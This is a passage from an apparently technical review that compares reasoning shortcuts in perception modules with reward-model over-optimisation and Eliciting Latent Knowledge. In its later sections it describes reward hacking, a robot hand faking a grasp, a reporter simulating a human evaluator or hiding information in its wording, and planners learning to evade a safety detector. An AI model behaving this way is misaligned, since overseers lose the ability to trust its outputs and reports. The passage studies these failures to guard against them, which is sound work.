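where $p(c_j)$ is the probability of the reading according to the prototypes and $\gamma$ is a temperature. The network then trains towards the weighted average of these readings. Suppose the sum is 10 and the candidates are (4, 6) with probability 0.30 and (9, 1) with 0.12. At $\gamma = 1$ their weights are 0.71 and 0.29. At $\gamma = 0.5$ they are 0.86 and 0.14, so a lower temperature favours the leader more strongly. With $\gamma = 1$ and every fitting reading stored, the update is the same as DeepProbLog's. The practical difference is that the list may be incomplete, so the method also works when there are too many readings to sum over.

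| Task | Digits or shapes right, no anchors | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Prototypes with stored readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27% | 85% | 96% |
| Visual Sudoku | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| Kand-Logic | Not run | 91% | 90% |

In visual Sudoku, a model must decide whether a four-by-four board of handwritten digits is valid. A valid board stays valid if every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 1, so a label for the whole board can't determine which digit is which. Without any labelled digits, the model classified 76% of boards correctly but identified only 32% of the digits. Adding four labelled pictures solved this problem.

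When Galván-López and colleagues tested each component, digit accuracy on Sudoku fell from 99% to 90% without anchors, and to 73% with anchors but only one stored candidate per example. Both parts are evidently necessary, but storing multiple candidates made the larger difference in this test, although the paper concludes that the anchors matter most. The method's main limitation is that someone has to generate a representative list of valid readings, which may be difficult for irregular rules.

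### Training in stages and keeping a perception loss

With more labels, a developer can first train the perception module on them, then train the whole system on the task. The module is faithful after the first stage, but it can drift if the second stage uses only the task loss. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the perception loss in the objective with a weight $\lambda$, as in the joint training of concept bottleneck models.

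The effect of the weight $\lambda$ depends on whether the correct reading of the input is also best for the task, as it is with a correct fixed rule for digits. In that case the perception loss only has to break ties between readings, and any positive weight makes the correct one best, provided the labels cover every value in doubt. The weight can still affect whether training finds the correct reading.

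For quantities like the shop's demand forecast, the two losses pull in different directions and the weight sets a compromise. Demand was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the true mean was 50, and the cheapest order was 80. The average cost of reporting and ordering $q$ units can be written as $40 + 0.025(q-80)^2$. If the perception loss is the squared error against actual demand, the best report is

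$$q = \frac{0.025 \times 80 + \lambda \times 50}{0.025 + \lambda}$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Report | Too high as a forecast by | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30 | 40.0 |
| 0.0025 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 40.2 |
| 0.025 | 65 | 15 | 45.6 |
| 0.25 | 52.7 | 2.7 | 58.6 |
| Perception loss only | 50 | 0 | 62.5 |

No weight gives both the true mean and the lowest cost, so a separate ordering rule remains the better solution.

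The robot in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, described earlier, trains in stages like these, ending with reinforcement learning. It moves among people using laser distance scans. Its perception module outputs estimates for up to ten people, each with a confidence score and probability distributions for position and velocity.

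The developers can also choose whether the reinforcement-learning signal reaches the perception module. Blocking it keeps rewards from changing the module's output, but also keeps the module from adapting to the errors that matter most for steering. They conclude from simulations and trials on real robots that training the module and planner together improves how the robot behaves around people. This doesn't establish that the planner relies on the module's output, because the planner also receives features of the latest scan directly and could use them to avoid someone the module missed.

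On MNIST-EvenOdd, networks that were pretrained on labelled pictures and then trained only on the task, without the perception loss, scored between 39 and 55, far below the prototype versions. Keeping a loss on the same ten pictures did not reliably solve this. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that ordinary networks trained this way were unstable and sensitive to how much unlabelled data they received. With more unlabelled examples, the task loss can more easily pull the module towards a shortcut that the few labels do not rule out for other pictures.

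### What happens on real driving scenes

The results on the BDD-OIA dashcam images are much weaker. *Right for the Right Reasons* labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts, which takes 2,646 judgements, under 1% of the work of labelling 16,000 frames:

| Training with DeepProbLog | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 8 | 82% |
| Pretraining on 126 images | 5 | 85% |
| Prototypes from 126 images | 16 | 35% |

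Prototypes doubled the concept score, but 16 out of 100 is still poor, and the standard deviations were 13 and 15 points, so even the gain is uncertain. The fall in collapse is clearer. The module reported a much wider range of concept combinations, though a wider range can still be wrong. Pretraining on the same images gained nothing. (The scores can't be compared directly with those in the earlier driving experiment, where action labels alone gave 39.)

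Prototypes work better for digits than for a concept like "obstacle", which can be a parked van, a fallen branch or a roadworks barrier. A dashcam frame also shows many concepts at once, so two frames with the same pedestrian label may have little else in common.

Full concept labels helped more in that earlier experiment, raising concept F1 from 39 to 60 while lowering the action score by about three points. The overview reports that concept labels, prototypes, entropy and abductive pseudo-labels do not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. It lists no BDD-OIA results for a second task, extra rules, smoothing, reconstruction, contrastive learning or separate processing. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work. The near-perfect scores on digits therefore do not justify expecting a handful of labels to work as well in driving.

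### Choosing which cases to label

If the developer can list the readings that fit the task, they can use the list to choose which labels to collect. In a procedure proposed by Takemura and colleagues, the developer counts how many different answers the remaining readings give for each value, asks an annotator about the value with the most, deletes every reading that disagrees with the annotator, and repeats.

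Across the readings that fit the two sums, a 4 or a 5 can take ten different values, and a 2 or a 3 can take six. Labelling a 4 leaves six readings. A 5 has the same value in all of them, so labelling a 5 next would add nothing, while labelling a 3 leaves only the correct one. In MNIST-Half, labelling any one of 2, 3 and 4 is enough, and labels for 0 and 1 add nothing because the sums already determine them. MNIST-EvenOdd needs labels for one even digit and one odd digit.

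Takemura and colleagues also tested an automatic repair that finds a surviving shortcut, fixes one value that the shortcut gets wrong, and searches again. The results agree with these counts. The repair needed one fixed value for MNIST-Half and two for MNIST-EvenOdd. It needed 21 for BDD-OIA, which has 21 outputs, so the traffic rules did not reduce the number of labels needed for the hand-made driving examples used in the test.

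For SDD-OIA, another driving task with 21 outputs, they report that the repair did not succeed within 100 rounds and relate this to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair. That explanation doesn't fit the procedure they describe, because each round fixes an output not fixed before, so 21 rounds must always be enough. The failure more likely lies in the implementation or the encoding of the task.

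The procedure chooses values, but the annotator still has to label pictures of them. To separate two concepts, some pictures must show one without the other, such as a pedestrian at a green light or a red light on an empty street. A frame with both a pedestrian and a red light doesn't help, because a module that has swapped the two concepts still outputs both as present and matches the label.

When there are too many readings to list, the developer can ask for labels where an ensemble such as BEARS is most uncertain. Marconato and colleagues report that this takes fewer labels than relying on an ordinary model's uncertainty, because an ordinary model is usually confident in its shortcut. They also recommend first labeling the concepts whose confusion would do the most harm, since some distinctions, such as the type of obstacle, may never affect an action.

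### An order of choice by label budget

Without intermediate labels, a developer should first process objects individually wherever they can be separated from the input, then count the wrong readings that still fit the task answers. If any remain, the developer should look for a second task whose answers are already recorded, or a true rule that those readings break. An entropy or contrastive term is worth adding when the readings merge different values and those values are about equally common. If every available task treats two values alike, as Sudoku does with its digits, the developer can't determine which is which without at least one label.

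A developer who can label only one to ten examples per value should label the values on which the interpretations that haven't been ruled out differ, or one example of every value if those interpretations can't be listed. The labeled examples work best as prototypes, with several training runs because a single run can fail. Pictures used as prototypes can't also be used for testing, so the developer should put about three more labeled pictures per value in a separate audit set.

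With hundreds or thousands of labels, direct supervision becomes practical. The developer should first label concepts that are dangerous to confuse, using inputs where one concept appears without the other. The perception loss should stay on throughout task training. If the audit set shows that the module still drifts, the developer can raise that loss's weight or stop the task loss from updating the module.

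For driving scenes, the published results support starting at this last level. If full labels are affordable, the safest arrangement is to train the perception module on them alone and then train the planner on the module's fixed outputs. This gives up any improvement in driving score that the task loss would have added.

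## Comparison with reward models and proxy objectives

If a developer trains a perception module on labels and then freezes it, later training on the task cannot change what its outputs mean. But a planner trained on those outputs can still exploit the module's mistakes. Suppose training penalises the planner whenever the module reports a pedestrian near the car. The planner can lower the penalty by keeping its distance from pedestrians, or by choosing positions from which the module fails to detect them. The same problem arises when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second network, called a reward model.

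### From human judgements to a training target

A reward model learns from people's judgements of outputs. In the usual method, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until the following formula fits the recorded choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

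If answer $a$ scores one point higher than the other answer, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. The developer then keeps the reward model fixed and trains a language model to earn high scores from it, usually by reinforcement learning. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

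A reward model is one kind of proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the developer wants. Other proxies don't need a learned model to score outputs. For example, many driving planners are trained to minimize their distance from a human driver's path, and a network without cameras did well on that measure by using the car's own speed. This fits Goodhart's law, the general pattern that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

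| | Perception trained on task success | Optimisation against a reward model | Training on a measurable proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Digit reader trained on sums | Chatbot trained on a reward model's scores | Planner trained on distance from a human's path |
| What is labelled | The final answer | Which of two outputs is better | Nothing beyond the measurement |
| What is adjusted | The module, on a given set of inputs | The outputs that the fixed reward model scores | The whole system |
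| What the pressure exploits | Wrong readings that lead to right answers | Outputs that the reward model overrates | Ways to improve the measure without serving the aim |
| How failure shows | Labelled inputs, new combinations or a second task expose it, while the task score looks perfect | The score rises while people's opinion of the outputs stalls or falls | The measure improves while other tests, such as kerb hits, do not |
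| What repairs it | Labels for the intended quantity, a second task, constraints | New judgements of the optimised outputs, more comparisons, less optimisation | A measure closer to the aim, further measures, more varied tests |

Training a digit reader on sums differs from training a chatbot against a reward model mainly in what changes during training. The digit reader changes how it interprets a fixed set of pictures, whereas the chatbot changes the answers that a fixed reward model has to score. The digit reader can reach zero task error while misreading every digit, because the sums may not determine the digits. A reward model that scores nearly every ordinary answer correctly can still be a bad target, because optimisation favours the answers it scores too highly.

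### How a rare error takes over

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these answers exactly right. The only exception is one answer in a thousand that consists of nothing but apologies. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model scores it 6. This reward model orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. With best-of-n sampling, the system picks an apology whenever at least one of the $n$ answers is an apology, which has probability $1 - 0.999^n$:

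| Answers to choose from | Apology chosen | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | Almost always | 6.0 | −3.0 |

The score keeps rising, while the true quality rises at first and then falls far below its starting point. A digit reader with the same error rate, misreading one picture in a thousand at random, would still get about 99.8% of sums of two digits right, because its training doesn't select for pictures it misreads.

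*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model during training, using the language model's internal states, so that the reward model is no longer a fixed target.

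According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy gives little protection because optimisation can concentrate on outputs where the model's error is large and positive. Its accuracy on those outputs therefore matters more than its accuracy on the comparisons it learned from. Tests on random answers can miss these errors. In the example, 300 random answers would include no apology 74% of the time, but if the system chose each answer from 1,000, about 190 of the 300 would be apologies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts, and safety and calibration checks.

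### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

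They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimised one, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

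Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL divergence penalty, which developers often add to keep the language model close to its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

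Gao and colleagues discuss their results using the four types of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Regressional effects come from random error in the score. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, because on average half of its score is error. Choosing higher scores still improves quality on average, so this kind of error can't explain the decline in quality. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, which arise when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better up to a point, but a reward model trained only on fairly short answers would keep rewarding extra length.

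In a causal effect, the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but adding words won't make an answer more informative. An adversarial effect requires a model that actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models.

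Developers often collect new judgements of the optimised outputs and train a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. The extra rounds reduce the loss described by $\beta$, but not the part of the apparent gain that comes from random error.

Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on the preference data itself, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

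### What more comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution and show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

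where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. If $K$ is small, the language model can't make full use of what the comparisons reveal. If $K$ is much larger than $\log M$, the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide further changes. For best-of-n sampling, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so the formula implies that twice as many comparisons support choosing from roughly twice as many answers.

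They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the best gold score over different values of $n$, up to 8,192. Taken at face value, the formula implies that using 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

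The results clearly support such diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for taking the square root of $\log M$ is weaker, since a curve based on $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%. With noisy labels (about a third of the choices reversed), $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noiseless.

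The theory explains why the gains level off, but not why quality later falls. The theory's proxy scores each answer by its expected true quality given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers expected quality. Quality falls only if the proxy has systematic errors, like the one that overrated apologies.

Aouad and colleagues also describe earlier studies that combined several reward models to score each answer. This reduced over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran one of the studies, concluded that it did not eliminate it. Several reward models can agree because they make the same mistake, as can perception modules trained on the same task.

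A proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation is hard to find. Aouad and colleagues summarise a 2022 result by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who called a proxy unhackable if improving it can never make the true reward worse. Apart from trivial cases, such a proxy must rank all ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward, which is nearly as demanding as knowing the true reward.

### Many rewards that fit the same behaviour

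Reward models also have a problem that closely resembles reasoning shortcuts. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, even if the data is unlimited and free of errors. For example, adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the choices predicted by the comparison formula above, because the formula uses only the differences between those scores. The added points are harmless when the system picks an answer to that prompt, but they mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts.

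Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a more general version for tasks with several steps. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states where the task ends), and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

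where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, so the total from a given starting state changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, and the best behaviour stays the same.

Take a robot that earns 10 points for going from a hall through a corridor to the kitchen, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Let $\Phi$ be 5 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere:

| Move | Original reward | Reward with $\Phi$ | Bonus for entering the corridor only |
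|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Corridor back to hall | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total for going straight to the kitchen | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Total for going back and forth for ever | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

The rewards in the first two columns differ at every move, yet both make the kitchen the best destination, so someone watching the robot's best behaviour couldn't tell which reward it was following. The bonus in the last column teaches the robot never to reach the kitchen, though it may look like a helpful hint. Ng and colleagues traced known failures of this kind to bonuses that no function $\Phi$ can produce. They proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only safe changes are adding differences of this form and multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

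In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions fit each of several kinds of data. They call a reward partially identifiable if the data narrow it down without determining it. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, demonstrations of the best behaviour don't need to determine the reward if the developer only wants that behaviour in the same environment.

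The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot works in a building where a door opens half the time it is pushed, and the true reward is 10 if it opens and 0 if it sticks. A learned reward of 0 for opening and 10 for sticking has the same average, 5, so it leads to the same choices in that building. In a building where the door opens 90% of the time, the true average is 9, but the learned one is 1. If a detour is worth 4, the robot will wrongly take it. Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the environment can expose errors of any size like this. The error in the module that reported pedestrians as red lights similarly did no harm until the rule changed.

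Asking people whether an opened door is better than a stuck one would have prevented the mistake, just as a label for the pedestrian would have. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If people prefer one result 73% of the time and another 88%, the percentages show how strong the preferences are, whereas consistent choices show only their order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on unlimited data and on knowing exactly how people's choices vary. They also suggest learning from several environments, which removes ambiguity much as training a perception module on a second task does.

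### When people can't see the truth

More labels help only if the people who supply them can tell what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, examines what happens when they can't. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

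To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering internally. The developer adds a reporter, a network that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and trains it on situations that people can judge with confidence. Two kinds of reporter fit all the training data. One, which the report calls the direct translator, answers from the system's own information, while the other, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

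| Situation | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond visibly gone | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Obvious tampering hides the theft | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Undetectable tampering hides the theft | No | "No" | "Yes" |

A reporter that answers truthfully and a human simulator have the same training loss, as the faithful digit reader and a shortcut do. If the labels contain mistakes that people typically make, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them. Direct labels for the intended quantity were the most reliable remedy for shortcuts in the digit problem. This problem is harder in that respect, because the reporter already trains on such labels and nobody can provide correct ones for the last row.

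To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues consider having one person tamper with the camera and supply the true answer while another only watches the video. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer could still fit those labels and miss tampering that no person would understand. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the vault system may still have information that people and their assistants lack. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem in the worst case. They reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, so their argument doesn't show which reporter ordinary training would produce.

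One family of later proposals closely resembles training perception on task success, because the developer rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI system do a task. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this can fail. The reporter can hide information in the wording of its answers, and the second system can learn to decode it, so the answers become useful without being true. Concept bottleneck models show the same kind of leakage, except that they hide the extra information in decimals instead of sentences. Restricting the wording helps, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

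Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems about systems that perform optimally under every change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every such system ends up giving the answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that treats all optimal systems alike may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator. This second result is weaker than the title suggests, because it shows that such a method cannot guarantee an honest system but does not give the probability of failure. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings instead of only its answers.

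### A learned judge for a perception task

The problems combine when a reward model scores the task used to train a perception module. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Suppose such a robot also has a module that uses a camera and touch sensors to detect whether the hand is holding the ball. If the module outputs "held", the robot stops; otherwise it tries again. The reward model was trained on feedback from people who saw only the video, so it rewards the robot for stopping when the ball appears to be in its hand.

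| Real state | On video | With a faithful module | With a module that reports what looks held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in hand | Looks held | Stops, reward | Stops, reward |
| Hand in front of the ball | Looks held | Tries again, no reward yet | Stops, reward |
| Hand away from the ball | Looks empty | Tries again | Tries again |

Training makes this module less accurate, as it did the demand forecast, because the shortcut earns more reward than an accurate module would. Training also changes how often each state occurs. Suppose a real grasp works on 60% of attempts, while putting the hand in front of the ball passes for a grasp on 95%. If the robot switched to faking the grasp, its judged success would rise from 60% to 95%, its real success would fall to zero, and the module would report "held" nearly every time.

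New human judgements wouldn't correct this if people still watched the same video. They would need other evidence, such as a second camera view or the weight of the lifted ball. Christiano and colleagues also think extra sensors are worth having, but doubt they would be enough against a system that could plan around them. A scale would probably be enough for a robot hand that found a misleading pose by chance.

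Gao and colleagues didn't measure this kind of error, because they treated their gold model's scores as the truth. The closest experimental evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who reported reward hacking in a vision-language model trained with a weak judge of its perception.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some tasks have a success condition that can't be faked, such as matching a correctly recorded sum of two digits or winning a chess game under enforced rules. Friedl and colleagues draw a similar line between evaluators that observe the truth and those that have to infer it. When the evaluator observes the truth, there are no overrated outputs for the system to find. The system can still learn shortcuts, though, so a perfect test of the final answer removes the danger of over-optimisation but doesn't make the meaning of the module's output any more certain.

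Many tasks fall between these cases. A computer can check exactly whether a program passes a set of tests, but the tests may not cover everything the program is supposed to do, so passing them can be an incomplete proxy.

The remedies also differ. Stopping training early can keep a chatbot near the peak of its true quality, but it doesn't help a digit reader that has started to favour a wrong reading. More comparisons slowly improve a reward model, whereas further sums can't rule out any more shortcuts once the training data includes every combination of digits.

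Changing the module is easiest to distinguish from changing its inputs when the data are fixed. A car or a robot affects what its cameras see next, so training the whole system on task success can change both the module's interpretation and its inputs. Even if the module is fixed, the planner can find inputs that the module misreads, as in the pedestrian example. Similarly, if the developer trains the planner on vetoes from the separate detector that can reject dangerous paths, the planner may learn to find paths on which the detector misses the hazard. The developer should keep the detector that runs in the car out of the planner's training, and test it on the paths that the trained planner chooses.
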